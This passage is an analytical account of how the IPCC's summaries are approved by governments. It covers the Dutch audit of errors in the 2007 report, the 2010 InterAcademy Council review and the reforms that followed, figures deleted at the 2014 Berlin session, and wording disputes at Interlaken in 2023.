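Only one of the 32 statements contained an error. The number of Africans whom climate change would expose to more water stress by 2020 should have been 90 to 220 million, not 75 to 250 million. The auditors commented on seven other statements, and three of those comments were major. One was about the sentence on African yields, and another was about a generalisation from cattle in Bolivia and Argentina to livestock across Latin America. In the chapters, the auditors found nine inaccurate statements, including the two that the press had reported, and rated three as major. The major error that the press had not reported was about South African fisheries, where the authors had turned a projected fall in the frequency of extreme wind and turbulence into a fall in the productivity of the fishery. The chapters also contained four wrong references.

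The agency concluded from these results that no error undermined the main conclusions on regional impacts, and BBC News' *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report* led with that finding. Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, thought the audit was considerably more critical of the IPCC than the agency's press release suggested. The results support both readings, since few statements were wrong but more than a fifth of the most prominent ones could not be fully traced. The auditors did not check the chapters systematically, so the nine errors are a minimum. They were not specialists in climate impacts, and they checked only whether the text followed from its sources, without reassessing the science.

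The 32 statements were also overwhelmingly about harm. The Australia and New Zealand chapter listed six key risks and four key benefits, but the Synthesis Report's table mentioned one benefit. It left out African crops whose yields would probably rise and forestry gains in northern Asia. For water stress, it gave only the effect of climate change, although population growth alone would have a much larger effect, adding 1.5 to 2 billion people worldwide to those living in water-stressed areas by 2025.

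Martin Parry, who co-chaired Working Group II, told the auditors that he had asked for the main impacts that policymakers would have to face. He argued that most of these were negative because people have adapted their activities to the present climate and can exploit benefits without help from policy. PBL accepted that highlighting risks was legitimate, but said that the IPCC should have told readers it was doing so. Before they heard Parry's explanation, the auditors themselves had thought the summary was alarmist.

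The agency considered that governments, including the Dutch one, had "in effect" approved this emphasis when they accepted the summary. It inferred this from the outcome and cited no debate about it, so it is unclear whether delegates noticed what was missing. The case does not fit easily with the common complaint that approval waters findings down. Any delegation could have argued that the summary was unbalanced, yet governments agreed to one that was starker than the underlying chapters.

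### The leaked emails and the IPCC's response

The errors came to light soon after another controversy. In late 2009, somebody obtained and published emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, in England, and colleagues elsewhere, many of whom had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating and withholding data. No procedure for approving a summary could have tested these accusations, which were about the conduct of individual researchers.

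The press treated the emails and the errors as parts of one story. Official bodies in several countries then investigated. According to *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (Marder, 2010), reports from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain found flaws in specific numbers but largely upheld the finding that humans are changing the climate. A study that PBL published with the Dutch meteorological institute and Wageningen University in December 2009 had found that conclusion robust even after taking account of peer-reviewed papers that disputed it.

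The IPCC handled the errors badly. The InterAcademy Council noted criticism of the IPCC's "slow and inadequate responses" and urged it to learn to answer quickly and "with an appropriate tone". Gary Yohe, an economist and IPCC lead author, told Marder that an executive director could have responded quickly to the Himalayan mistake "rather than let it fester" while opponents used it to discredit the whole process.

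Some of the delay came from how the IPCC was organised. Governments made major decisions in plenary once a year, the Bureau met too rarely to make up for this, and the secretariat had ten staff. No body could approve even a minor correction to a published report between sessions, which is one reason the review committee recommended creating an executive committee. The IPCC's website had no page for corrections to AR4 until 2010, about three years after publication. PBL reported its own mistake about the Netherlands as soon as it found out, and the IPCC listed the correction on 27 April.

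By July the IPCC's tone was warmer, though hardly more self-critical. Its press release on the Dutch audit quoted Pachauri calling it "a useful acknowledgement of the IPCC's central role" as an independent source of knowledge (IPCC, 2010). The Dutch agency had published a list of errors and recommendations after parliament asked whether the IPCC was still reliable. Schiermeier (2010), reporting on the audit for *Nature*, quoted a comment that telling people to trust you because you are an expert "is just no longer enough".

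Opinion polls in the United States and Britain showed that public confidence in climate science had fallen, according to the InterAcademy Council. It is hard to say how much the errors contributed, because they came to light so soon after the emails and because the polls covered climate science in general rather than the IPCC's approved summaries.

The Dutch response is better evidence about government ownership of the findings, though it comes from one country. The Dutch government had approved both summaries in 2007. When the errors became public, the parliament declared that the IPCC's reliability, which should be beyond dispute, was now in question, and the environment minister ordered the audit. Ministers did not disown the findings, and the agency advised that the country's flood-protection policy needed no revision. But members of parliament and the press, who had taken no part in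 the approval, did not treat it as settling whether the findings were reliable.

### What delegates could have caught

PBL gave governments some of the credit for the small number of errors in the summary. Its auditors wrote that errors rarely get that far because the plenary approves the text line by line and word by word. The audit's findings are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Working Group II's summary had only about 15 pages, and its authors were supposed to pick the findings they trusted most, so it would probably have contained fewer errors than the chapters even without government review. In the only documented case of a government raising the right objection, India did so in writing before the approval session began.

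Delegates are well placed to notice a sentence that is unclear, surprisingly strong or about their own country, but not an error that also appears in the underlying chapter. The range for water stress is an example. The IPCC's authors added up the highest and lowest figures for five parts of Africa, although some of those extremes came from different runs of the same climate model. Even Nigel Arnell, who had published the original estimates and was a lead author in Working Group II, noticed the problem only later. Delegates could have debated the sentence at length without finding the error, and Arnell's paper did not contain the details that anyone else would have needed to correct it.

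Approval can also make a weak sentence look stronger than it is. Morocco's figure for dry years came from a study that nobody can now find. After two approval sessions, the world's governments had agreed to it, and it had a confidence rating that few readers would question.

PBL suggested that governments check the summary's sources before the session, with help from independent experts, and share the work among themselves. Such checks could take months. PBL concentrated on 32 statements in its own audit and published its findings about five months after the parliament's request.

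## The InterAcademy Council review of 2010 and the reforms that followed

In February 2010, weeks after the press reported the glacier error, the IPCC's leaders told member governments that they wanted an independent review of the panel's procedures. On 10 March, Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and Pachauri wrote to the InterAcademy Council to request one. The council, which has since become part of the InterAcademy Partnership, appointed a committee of twelve experts, including the chemist Mario Molina and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired it.

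The IPCC requested the review, and UNEP, one of its two parent organisations, commissioned it and paid for much of it under a $950,000 contract. Seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization also contributed money. The council had twelve outside experts check the draft, and its own board decided on publication. The committee had about four months because governments wanted to discuss the report at their October session in Busan, South Korea.

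The committee could examine how the IPCC prepares reports, manages itself and deals with the public. It did not examine climate science, or whether the reports represented that science correctly. Because of the second limit, it could describe line-by-line approval and collect opinions about it, but could not compare drafts with approved summaries to see whether governments had weakened the findings.

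The committee heard from IPCC and UN officials, and from scientists who disagreed about the IPCC's merits, at two meetings in Amsterdam and Montreal that the public could watch online. John Christy, a climate scientist from Alabama, told the committee that lead authors do not always cite views they disagree with. Smaller groups met experts in Brazil, China and the United States, where Santer, Schneider and Pielke took part. The committee also sent a questionnaire to government representatives, the scientific leaders of two assessments, and the IPCC's critics and supporters, and put it online for anyone to answer. More than 400 people contributed in speech or writing. They were not a representative sample, so their answers do not show how many authors or delegates shared any particular complaint.

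### What the committee said about approval

Questionnaire respondents raised more concerns and suggestions about line-by-line approval than about any other step in the process. Most agreed that government buy-in was important, but many worried that delegates reinterpreted findings in the final plenary for political reasons.

The committee thought two things limited this danger. First, governments have different political agendas, which "might cancel each other out". This can happen when two groups of countries push the same sentence in opposite directions. It is less likely when both find a sentence inconvenient, even for different reasons, because they can then agree to delete it. Second, co-chairs and lead authors can reject revisions that contradict the underlying report, although they have no formal way to stop deletions.

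The InterAcademy Partnership's report described the approval sessions more frankly. Sessions often end with an all-night meeting, which can give the most influence to the people with the most stamina and the countries with large delegations. Authors may also sit beside their own government's representative and have to either support a position that contradicts their report or oppose their government in public, which is especially awkward for those the government employs.

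Some respondents were more worried about the authors. They thought the summaries gave more prominence than the chapters did to findings that were well established, sensational or popular among lead authors. The committee accepted that condensing a huge report loses caveats, and that political considerations may influence the choice of messages "in subtle ways". It cited the Dutch audit's finding that governments had agreed to a summary focused on harm.

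The committee suggested two alternative changes. Under the first, governments would have to raise every issue before the plenary began and could not add new ones during it. Under the second, the plenary would approve the summary one section at a time and concentrate on its key messages, as it already does with the longer part of a Synthesis Report. The committee expected the second change to speed up approval and reduce the opportunity for political interference.

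It recommended neither. Its only formal recommendation on approval was that governments provide written comments before the plenary.

### Why the procedure survived

The committee did not explain why it stopped there, but its report suggests some reasons. It described the partnership between scientists and governments as the IPCC's major strength and judged the assessment process successful overall. It regarded the authors' presence at approval as the main protection for the summary's scientific credibility, which was a reason to keep them there rather than to exclude governments. It also said that it did not have time to address some issues.

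The committee's evidence gave only weak support for drastic reform. Respondents suspected political motives, but the committee had not measured any effect on the text. Every reform also needed the agreement of the governments whose powers were in question. The committee may have thought it pointless to propose that they give up any of those powers, although it did not say so.

Both alternatives would also have had drawbacks. If delegates could raise only issues they had submitted beforehand, they could not respond when another delegation's amendment changed the meaning of a sentence. If governments approved the summary section by section, they could later say they had never agreed to a particular line, which would defeat the purpose of getting their buy-in.

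Even the modest recommendation asked for something governments were already doing. The IPCC's *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010), in which its leaders answered each recommendation, explained that governments sent written comments on the summary, though the rules did not clearly require this. It added that comments from the floor could also improve the text. In its note for delegates, the IPCC (2010) secretariat also described written comments as current practice.

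The leaders themselves proposed writing an existing custom into the procedures. When governments and authors disagreed over whether a sentence matched the underlying report, they wrote, "the judgment of the authors determined the final wording". The rule would have given authors a written right, and Trenberth's account of Madrid suggests that chairs did not always observe the custom. But the 2018 version of the procedures still says only that the coordinating authors "should be consulted".

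Governments showed little interest in changing the approval process. The IPCC (2010) compiled late submissions from five of them before Busan. Belgium and Finland left approval off their lists of crucial or urgent reforms. Italy was willing to support agreed efforts to make the sessions more efficient. New Zealand gave the fullest answer. It found approval "tedious", but wrote that scientists do not always produce summaries that policymakers can understand, so governments need to negotiate at least part of the text. It mentioned the option of reopening a passage only if a majority of the plenary agreed, which went further than the committee's recommendation. But it warned that all governments must "own" the final text, and that taking away any member's right to challenge it would probably cause more problems.

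New Zealand's argument rests entirely on the need for government buy-in. It also shows why efficiency reforms make so little progress, since each one gives some country less opportunity to object.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *32nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-32)* (2010) records that delegates in Busan on 11–14 October 2010 argued at length about executive posts, terms of office and sources, but it records no debate about how they approve summaries. The IPCC has kept both line-by-line approval and the round of written comments that precedes it.

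### "High confidence" in vague statements

The committee was much more critical of how authors expressed uncertainty. The IPCC's guidance for the 2007 report had offered three scales, and each Working Group had preferred a different one.

| Scale | What it grades | Example | Working Group that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of understanding | The amount of evidence and the agreement among experts | "High agreement, much evidence" | III |
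| Confidence | The chance that a finding is correct | "High confidence" meant about 8 in 10 | II |
| Likelihood | The probability of a well-defined outcome | "Very likely" meant more than 90% | I |

The review was most critical of Working Group II's summary, which contained the sentence on African harvests. The summary gave high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them, and to others so vague that hardly anything could prove them wrong. To take an invented example, "Warming could affect some crops" is almost certainly true, because nearly any future harvest would be consistent with it. Labeling that sentence high confidence would be honest, but the label would make it look like a strong finding even though a minister would learn almost nothing from it.

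The committee blamed this partly on authors who ignored the guidance and partly on the guidance itself. The committee did not discuss approval by consensus, but it probably adds to the problem, since more than a hundred governments will agree more easily on a vague sentence than a precise one.

The committee recommended that IPCC authors stop using the confidence scale for ill-defined outcomes. It said they should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, print the numbers beside the words, and record how they reached each rating. The numbers mattered because studies had found that people interpret terms like "very unlikely" differently. The committee also thought that a confidence rating was redundant when a likelihood was given. It observed that one could have very high confidence that throwing two sixes is extremely unlikely, but that it is simpler to say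 the throw is extremely unlikely.

The IPCC accepted most of the review's findings on uncertainty but chose a different solution. Before the review came out, the IPCC's Working Group co-chairs had already begun to revise the uncertainty guidance, and an expert meeting in California had discussed it in July. In Busan, Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired Working Group I, said that authors were already implementing five of the six recommendations on uncertainty. Britain warned that the new guidelines could still be interpreted in different ways, and the Netherlands and Belgium wanted more on how authors should document their ratings. Governments asked the co-chairs to improve the text.

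The guidance for the fifth assessment kept the confidence scale but removed its numbers. "High confidence" had meant an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and it now expresses a judgement about the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. This prevents authors from attaching a false probability to an untestable sentence, but they can still assign high confidence to a vague sentence if the evidence for it is good.

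### Sources, reviewers and errors

The committee found that the IPCC's rules on grey literature were adequate but that authors followed them poorly. It rejected calls to allow only peer-reviewed sources, since journal articles made up only 36% of Working Group III's references in the third assessment, and much of the information needed comes from companies and energy agencies. The committee wanted clearer guidance on judging grey literature and a list of unacceptable types, and it wanted such sources visibly labelled in the reports. Many respondents thought the list should include newspaper articles, press releases and reports by advocacy groups.

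Delegates in Busan adopted a guidance note at once. It gives authors questions to ask about who wrote a source, how credible it is and how it reached its conclusions. Stocker said the co-chairs would add a list of unacceptable sources, such as blogs, social networking sites, online news reports and personal communications. His examples did not include reports by campaign groups, so the WWF report behind the Himalayan claim might still have been admissible, but an author who worked through the questions should have discovered that the date it gave came from a magazine. Governments also disagreed about whether the IPCC used too much grey literature. Mali thought it might use too little, particularly on developing countries, and Switzerland pointed out that the public can often get grey literature more easily than expensive journal articles.

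Nearly everyone who gave evidence wanted stronger Review Editors. The committee proposed that these editors write a summary of the most important comments on each chapter. Authors would answer those comments in detail and reply briefly to other substantive ones, but would not need to respond in writing to purely editorial ones. The IPCC's leaders agreed with the aim but noted that the extra summary would take time and add to the editors' workload. They had already started training Review Editors and recruiting more senior ones.

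The committee admitted that its proposals would not make the review independent, because the co-chairs responsible for a report also choose its Review Editors. It suggested that a separate group or an outside scientific body could oversee the editors, but recommended neither. The procedures that the IPCC (2011) issued after a session in Kampala, Uganda, in November 2011 kept the two rounds of review.

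The Earth Negotiations Bulletin considered a protocol for correcting errors perhaps the most important result of the Busan session, although it was not among the committee's formal recommendations. The protocol has a decision tree for different kinds of material and steps to prevent bias, so that authors do not simply judge complaints about their own work. Governments told the Bureau to finalise the protocol and use it. Field, the Working Group II co-chair, said he would start on the errors the morning after he got home. The Panel adopted the final version in Abu Dhabi in May 2011.

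Belgium had asked for procedures to publish corrections to approved summaries too. Summaries are harder to correct because governments have agreed to their wording line by line.

### Who runs the IPCC between sessions

The most ambitious recommendations were about management, and governments altered these the most. The review committee wanted an executive committee of no more than twelve people to take decisions between plenaries. Three members would come from outside the IPCC, including some from outside climate science. Peter Williams, a review committee member who presented the report in Busan, said organisations often appoint such people as a "voice of reason".

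Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other governments warned against more bureaucracy and wanted to define the proposed Executive Committee's functions before creating it. The proposal to include outside members split delegations along less familiar lines, with Britain, France and Slovenia in favor and the United States, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and others doubtful. The IPCC's leaders had argued that a panel of all the world's governments already had enough diversity of views, and suggested that any outsiders could serve as advisers without a vote. In Busan, governments agreed only to "work toward" a formal body. They set up the Executive Committee in Abu Dhabi the following May. It can act quickly, but it does not include the outside members, who were meant to make the IPCC more independent.

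The committee also proposed an elected executive director, a senior scientist who would run the secretariat and could speak for the IPCC. Finland, Italy and Britain supported the post. New Zealand questioned electing someone to a management job and thought the vice-chairs should stand in for the chair. Russia, with American and Brazilian support, preferred the title "Executive Secretary". Governments sent the question to a task group, but the IPCC has never created the post, and a Secretary still heads the secretariat.

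Governments also disagreed about term limits. The committee wanted to limit the chair and the Working Group co-chairs to one assessment, although the rules allowed two terms. Australia argued that twelve years or more was too long. China thought the existing terms suited developing countries and non-native English speakers, a point that Britain and Switzerland rejected. The Panel decided that any new rule would apply only to later elections, so Pachauri stayed in office for the fifth assessment. Hoesung Lee, who succeeded him in 2015, served a single term.

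Before Busan, Belgium and Britain had asked that nobody with a personal interest in the outcome lead the discussion of the review, and government delegates chaired the main groups. Yet on the last afternoon Pachauri read out the names of people he had chosen for the task groups that would settle the remaining questions. The United States, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and Germany objected, saying that the members should be countries and that each group should choose its own chairs. Pachauri then asked governments to raise their flags for the groups they wanted to join. Governments commented on the task groups' proposals until four days before the Abu Dhabi session (IPCC, 2011).

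### Conflicts of interest and public statements

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy in 2010, and the committee proposed one covering the IPCC's leaders, authors, Review Editors and technical staff. In their reply, the IPCC's leaders gave examples of possible conflicts, such as doing paid work for a climate-sensitive industry or editing a journal that publishes papers the IPCC relies on. Another was serving as both an author and a member of a national delegation at an approval session. That person would be defending the text on scientific grounds while helping a government negotiate it.

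In Busan, governments agreed to adopt a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, though the United States cautioned that it should not exclude volunteers who could make a valuable contribution. The Panel approved the policy in Abu Dhabi and the rules for applying it in Kampala. The policy applies to the groups the committee had listed, which do not include the government delegates who approve summaries, and it could hardly cover them, because a delegate's job is to represent a government's interests. The policy therefore protects the drafting of a report but has little effect on what happens to the summary afterwards.

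Apart from slow responses, the committee's main concern about communications was that IPCC leaders had made statements that sounded like support for particular climate policies. It thought that advocacy could only damage the IPCC's credibility. In Busan, delegates agreed to develop a strategy setting out who may speak for the IPCC and on what, and the Panel adopted it in June 2012. Governments and scientists both wanted the IPCC to avoid advocacy, because governments did not want to be told what to do and authors did not want their findings to look like a campaign.

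Governments were more reluctant to loosen their control over the topics reports cover. The committee had suggested letting scientists adjust a report's approved outline without waiting for another plenary, but the leaders replied that this was for the Panel to decide. Scientists from developing countries had also complained that the officials who nominate authors sometimes put politics ahead of expertise. In Busan, governments noted that formal selection criteria already existed and asked a task group to consider improvements.

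### Whether the reforms worked

After Busan, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that governments had settled the procedural questions more easily because these were less political and relied on existing scientific methods. The decisions of the next two years fit that judgement. Governments moved fastest on rules for authors, such as those on sources, uncertainty and errors. They moved more slowly on management and barely changed their own role in approving summaries.

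No error in a later IPCC report has caused a public dispute as large as the Himalayan one, and the new rules for authors may well have helped. But authors and reviewers who remembered 2010 had good reason to be careful anyway, and critics might have found less to publicise, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rules.

The approval sessions did not become easier, as the long overruns of 2022 and 2023 show. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the first Working Group III assessment under the reformed rules. They removed several figures from it, and none of the reforms prevented this.

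## Berlin 2014: the figures governments removed

Governments met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve Working Group III's summary. Brigitte Knopf wrote on the blog RealClimate that the full report had more than 2,000 pages and 235 authors from 58 countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) lists representatives of 107 countries at the session. Governments removed four figures on countries' emissions, the text around them, and most of a section on international cooperation. They were also negotiating a new UNFCCC agreement, which they planned to conclude in Paris in late 2015.

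### Emissions by income group

The UNFCCC divides countries into lists. Annex I names those that counted as developed in 1992, and only they took on binding emissions limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Economies grew afterwards, but the lists hardly changed. South Korea and Saudi Arabia, for example, had high incomes by 2014 but were still outside Annex I. The Berlin draft instead grouped countries by income, as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high.

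*IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock 2014) reports that the deleted material showed economic growth was the largest single driver of emissions. The material also showed that the most industrialised countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution, but that in the last decade their emissions had started to flatten while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Another deleted chart traced much of the recent growth to Asia (Howard 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*). Rich countries disliked the implication that they owed more because of their past emissions, while emerging economies objected to the suggestion that an agreement would need cuts from them.

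*The Politics of Approval* reproduces the written comments on the final draft in which both camps had made their case. The IPCC removed most country names, but Hughes could usually tell from the arguments which side a comment came from. One government on the developed side called a sentence about rich countries' historical responsibility biased and incorrect, because developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft highlighted the years from 2000 to 2010, although a trend over such a short period depends heavily on where it starts and ends. It also wanted emissions per person included. Both governments could cite true numbers, because 48% of emissions spread over most of the world's population is a small amount per person.

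A contact group failed to solve the problem in three days of work. The opponents of income categories said they worried that policymakers would use the summary in negotiating the new agreement. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and one of the report's lead authors, told Howard that the opponents included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Developing countries argued that linking emissions to income drew attention away from the countries that had industrialised first, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Common Dreams (2014). Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation, saw the charts as a "first step for developed countries of avoiding responsibilities".

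These governments objected because they feared how others would use the figures, and that fear was reasonable. Brazil and Malaysia were not on the Annex I list, so they had no binding emissions limits. An approved chart sorted by income would have helped anyone who wanted to replace that list. But if the charts were unbalanced, as China believed, adding the series it had asked for would have been a better remedy than deleting them. Deletion also hurt the objectors, because it removed the evidence of rich countries' historical share of emissions. Victor and two colleagues pointed out that without country data, readers would find it harder to see how trade affects emissions.

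### The section on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, shared responsibility with Zou Ji for the chapter on international agreements and the matching section of the summary. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014) reproduces the letter he sent to the Working Group's co-chairs after the session. The plenary reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday. When delegates would not discuss the text there, the co-chairs set up a contact group and gave it two hours. The group began at about 11 p.m., and the plenary approved the result at around 3 a.m.

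By then almost 75% of the text had gone, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. Much of the argument was about how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. The draft summary said the protocol did not directly regulate emissions from countries outside Annex I, "which have grown rapidly over the past decade". In the written comments, one government had asked the authors to delete this uncomfortable fact. Another had asked them to write "the group of" such countries, which would have made the sentence more accurate because emissions had grown fast in only some of them.

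Stavins blamed the procedure rather than particular countries or their delegates, who he thought were doing their jobs. Nearly all the delegates in the group, from rich and poor countries alike, treated text as unacceptable if it clashed with their negotiating positions. Several said they were UNFCCC negotiators. They were being asked to approve a critical assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated, which Stavins called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

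Stavins also wrote that, under IPCC rules, one country's dissent could halt the process until the others appeased it. Formally, the others could have recorded the dissent and gone ahead. But at midnight, with two hours left, a chair would have had to do this for one sentence after another, with different governments objecting to different sentences. In practice, by his account, one or two countries were enough to remove an example or a sentence.

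### What survived elsewhere

Governments accepted the chapters and the Technical Summary without changing them. A week after publishing his letter, Stavins complained in *Understanding the IPCC* that some commentators had used the letter to attack the whole organisation. He stressed that governments had deleted text from his section of the Summary for Policymakers but added none. The Technical Summary was under 100 pages, three times as long as the Summary for Policymakers, but he considered it no more technical and urged the IPCC to direct the public to it.

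The deleted findings are still in the report's chapters, so a scientist loses almost nothing. But a minister's adviser who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect they exist, because governments also removed the summary's references to the chapters' material on country groups.

The surviving text also carries less political weight. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman 2014), written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, reports that twelve developing countries placed reservations or "conditions of acceptance" on the underlying report and the Technical Summary. They included Bolivia, India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, but also the Maldives and the Bahamas, low-lying island states that have little to gain from weak climate policy. If a negotiator quotes the income figures from the Technical Summary, another can reply that governments never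 approved them and that some objected to the document they come from.

### The authors disagree about the remedy

Several authors in Berlin had joked that the document should be called a summary *by* policymakers, and the phrase spread. In July the journal *Science* published three papers by report authors, one of which printed deleted figures. According to Howard, Brad Wible, a *Science* editor, wrote in an introduction to the papers that some people feared political interests had overstepped, while others thought governments should take an even more explicit part in writing the summaries.

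The co-chairs, Ottmar Edenhofer, Ramón Pichs and Youba Sokona, had already answered Stavins in a letter of 28 April, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They said that the approved text was scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to it too. They also acknowledged that the text had shrunk because governments "were unlikely to approve all of the findings presented". This defends the summary's accuracy, but Stavins had complained that it was incomplete, not that it was wrong. The authors' agreement to the remaining sentences is no evidence about the ones that were removed.

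Edenhofer gave the same defence in July. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he said "no" when asked whether policymakers had written the summary, though he would have liked wider agreement on how to evaluate past climate policies.

Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi were the most critical in *Science*, objecting that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust after years of work and review. Victor told Howard that he would prefer a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists, but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. He expected consensus-based intergovernmental bodies to keep handling political topics badly, and suggested that the public look to national assessments instead.

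Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, defended government approval of the summary. They thought talk of government overreach rested on a "misleadingly simple interpretation". According to the SEI's summary, *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that shielding the IPCC summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, because approval gives governments a stake in it that they do not have in the chapters. They wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and earlier.

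Victor called this "overly optimistic". He said almost none of the 38,000 comments on the report had hinted at the fight over country data. His recollection is hard to reconcile with the comments that Hughes collected, or with the approval of the report's outline years before, when large emitters had resisted any analysis of country categories. But this evidence gives little support to Dubash and colleagues either, because the two sides knew about the disagreement for years and were no closer to settling it in Berlin. Earlier talks might have produced a fairer set of charts, but they seem less likely to have persuaded a government to approve a chart that weakened its position in an ongoing negotiation.

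The third paper was by Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who headed the Working Group's support unit. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the routes to different climate goals, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. Where facts and values are hard to separate, they wanted the IPCC to set out the competing views openly and to analyse how past policies had worked. But governments would have to approve this map as well. In Berlin, either the delegates who disliked one way of grouping countries did not ask for several groupings side by side with equal prominence, or they did and the contact group could not agree on it.

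Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and author of the report who had not written any of the three papers, took a middle position. He told Howard that the summary looked like a "censored version" of the authors' work, but that moving policymakers away from the process would be a mistake. Stavins partly agreed. He credited approval with making governments pay attention, and thought it "hardly trivial" that they had unanimously agreed that humans were changing the climate. The following year, Stavins, Edenhofer, Kolstad and three others published reform proposals in *Science*, according to the German science news service idw.

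### The threat to resign

Later in 2014, IPCC authors had more success when they saved the Synthesis Report's paragraph on climate justice by threatening to resign. Broome's account shows that authors have bargaining power while delegates still need them. Stavins and Victor's team protested after the approval, when governments already had their summary. Publishing the deleted figures embarrassed the IPCC but could not restore them, and Hughes calls such actions largely symbolic. If the Synthesis Report authors had resigned, governments would have had a summary without the people who could vouch for it.

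The threat to leave also required the authors to act together. Broome wrote in *The Philosophers' Magazine* (2014) that, while drafting an earlier summary, authors defended their favourite sentences and he, the only philosopher left, formed a firm alliance with the economists. Few paragraphs have a group of authors willing to give up years of unpaid work over them. Delegates would soon stop believing authors who threatened to leave over every deletion. The account of the threat comes from one participant, who could see that delegates became more cooperative but could only infer why.

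### Which findings governments contest

Governments in Berlin kept the finding that economic growth drives global emissions, and according to Knopf, Edenhofer put it at the front of his presentation of the report. They removed the same finding broken down by countries' income after delegates objected to showing whose emissions were growing.

In other disputes too, delegates could see which country would have to pay more, emit less or accept blame. In 1995, Working Group III's draft for the second assessment contained economists' estimates of the value of a human life, which were higher for rich countries. Developing countries could not accept them, and the Working Group needed an extra session to finish. In Berlin, Saudi Arabia and other major fossil-fuel producers weakened statements that ending subsidies for oil, gas and coal would help to reduce emissions, according to the Associated Press.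 The Kyoto passage was about how well a treaty made by the governments in the room had worked.

Governments approve findings about the whole world more easily, even drastic ones. Edenhofer's other main message was that nearly all power stations burning fossil fuels without capturing their carbon would have to close by the end of the century. Coal and oil exporters probably disliked this message, but it set no deadline for any individual country.

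Governments sometimes contest sentences about physical science, as they did in Madrid. Hughes traces how Saudi Arabia questioned the certainty of the science over several assessments, then turned in the sixth to softening passages on cutting emissions and phasing out fossil fuels. As evidence of human influence accumulated, the argument moved to who should act on it. Most of these cases are known because authors or reporters made them public, so changes that were never publicized may follow a different pattern.

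### Sending the contested questions elsewhere

Some researchers have concluded that the IPCC should leave the most controversial political questions to separate processes, independent of both the IPCC and governments. De Pryck cites Mike Hulme and colleagues (2010) and Victor (2015) for this proposal. At a workshop in Berlin in February 2015, twenty-four experts discussed assessments that would complement the IPCC's, according to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Project and Collaborators Examine IPCC*.

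The proposal suits the Kyoto passage well. Whether a treaty has worked is a self-contained question with its own literature and chapter, and a panel of scholars could answer it without the approval of the treaty's parties. Stavins came close to proposing this when he wrote that the IPCC should not ask governments to approve text on international cooperation unanimously.

Leaving political questions to another body would work badly for the figures that grouped countries by income. Explaining why emissions are rising, or how trade affects them, requires dividing the world into groups of countries, so a mitigation report without that analysis would be missing much of its subject. Someone would also have to decide which questions were too political for the IPCC. Governments already approve the outline of each report, so they would probably make that decision, and they could use it to exclude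 whatever they found inconvenient.

A separate body would also lack the benefit of government approval. Edenhofer and his colleagues thought the IPCC's reports had authority largely because governments had accepted every word of the summaries, according to Factory Magazin's *World climate reports need more policy relevance*. Independent scholars could publish the income charts without anyone's consent, as Victor's team did in *Science*, but Brazil or China would have no more reason to accept them there than in Berlin.

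## What changes between the draft and the approved summary

The disputes in Madrid and Berlin are well known because scientists and reporters wrote about them. They may be extreme cases of what happens to most sentences, or exceptions in sessions where delegates mainly ask for clearer wording. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing drafts with approved summaries, counting governments' comments and recording who objects to what.

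### Four passages at Interlaken

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report. Much of the draft came word for word from earlier reports in the same cycle, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023). Governments had already approved the summaries of those reports, so they could hardly dispute the findings and argued instead over which ones to repeat and in how much detail. The table lists four disputes from the opening paragraphs, which describe how much the Earth has warmed and why.

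| Subject | Draft | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | Gave both "around 1.1°C" and the more precise 1.09°C | India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia saw no need for both; the United States and the Netherlands feared that dropping 1.1°C would confuse readers | Only 1.09°C in this paragraph; the summary's opening statement still gives 1.1°C |
| Speed of warming over the last 50 years | Used the term "global warming" | India and China thought the sentence was out of context, and India wanted to delete it | The sentence stayed, with "global surface temperature" as Saudi Arabia proposed |
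| Greenhouse gases | Named carbon dioxide and methane in parentheses | India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the parentheses | No parentheses, but a new footnote gives each gas's contribution |
| Past carbon dioxide emissions | Focused on 1990–2019 | India, with five other emerging economies, wanted the earlier period too | Both periods: 58% of emissions in 1850–1989 and 42% in 1990–2019 |

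The argument about gases was the most complicated. New Zealand suggested "carbon dioxide followed by methane", wording that would have shown which gas mattered more. The authors accepted this, and Togo and Niger said it would help countries with limited resources to set priorities. Saudi Arabia and China objected that the two gases contribute differently in the short and long term. A huddle then moved the information to the footnote. The approved summary therefore contains more information than the draft, but ministers who skip footnotes will learn less from it.

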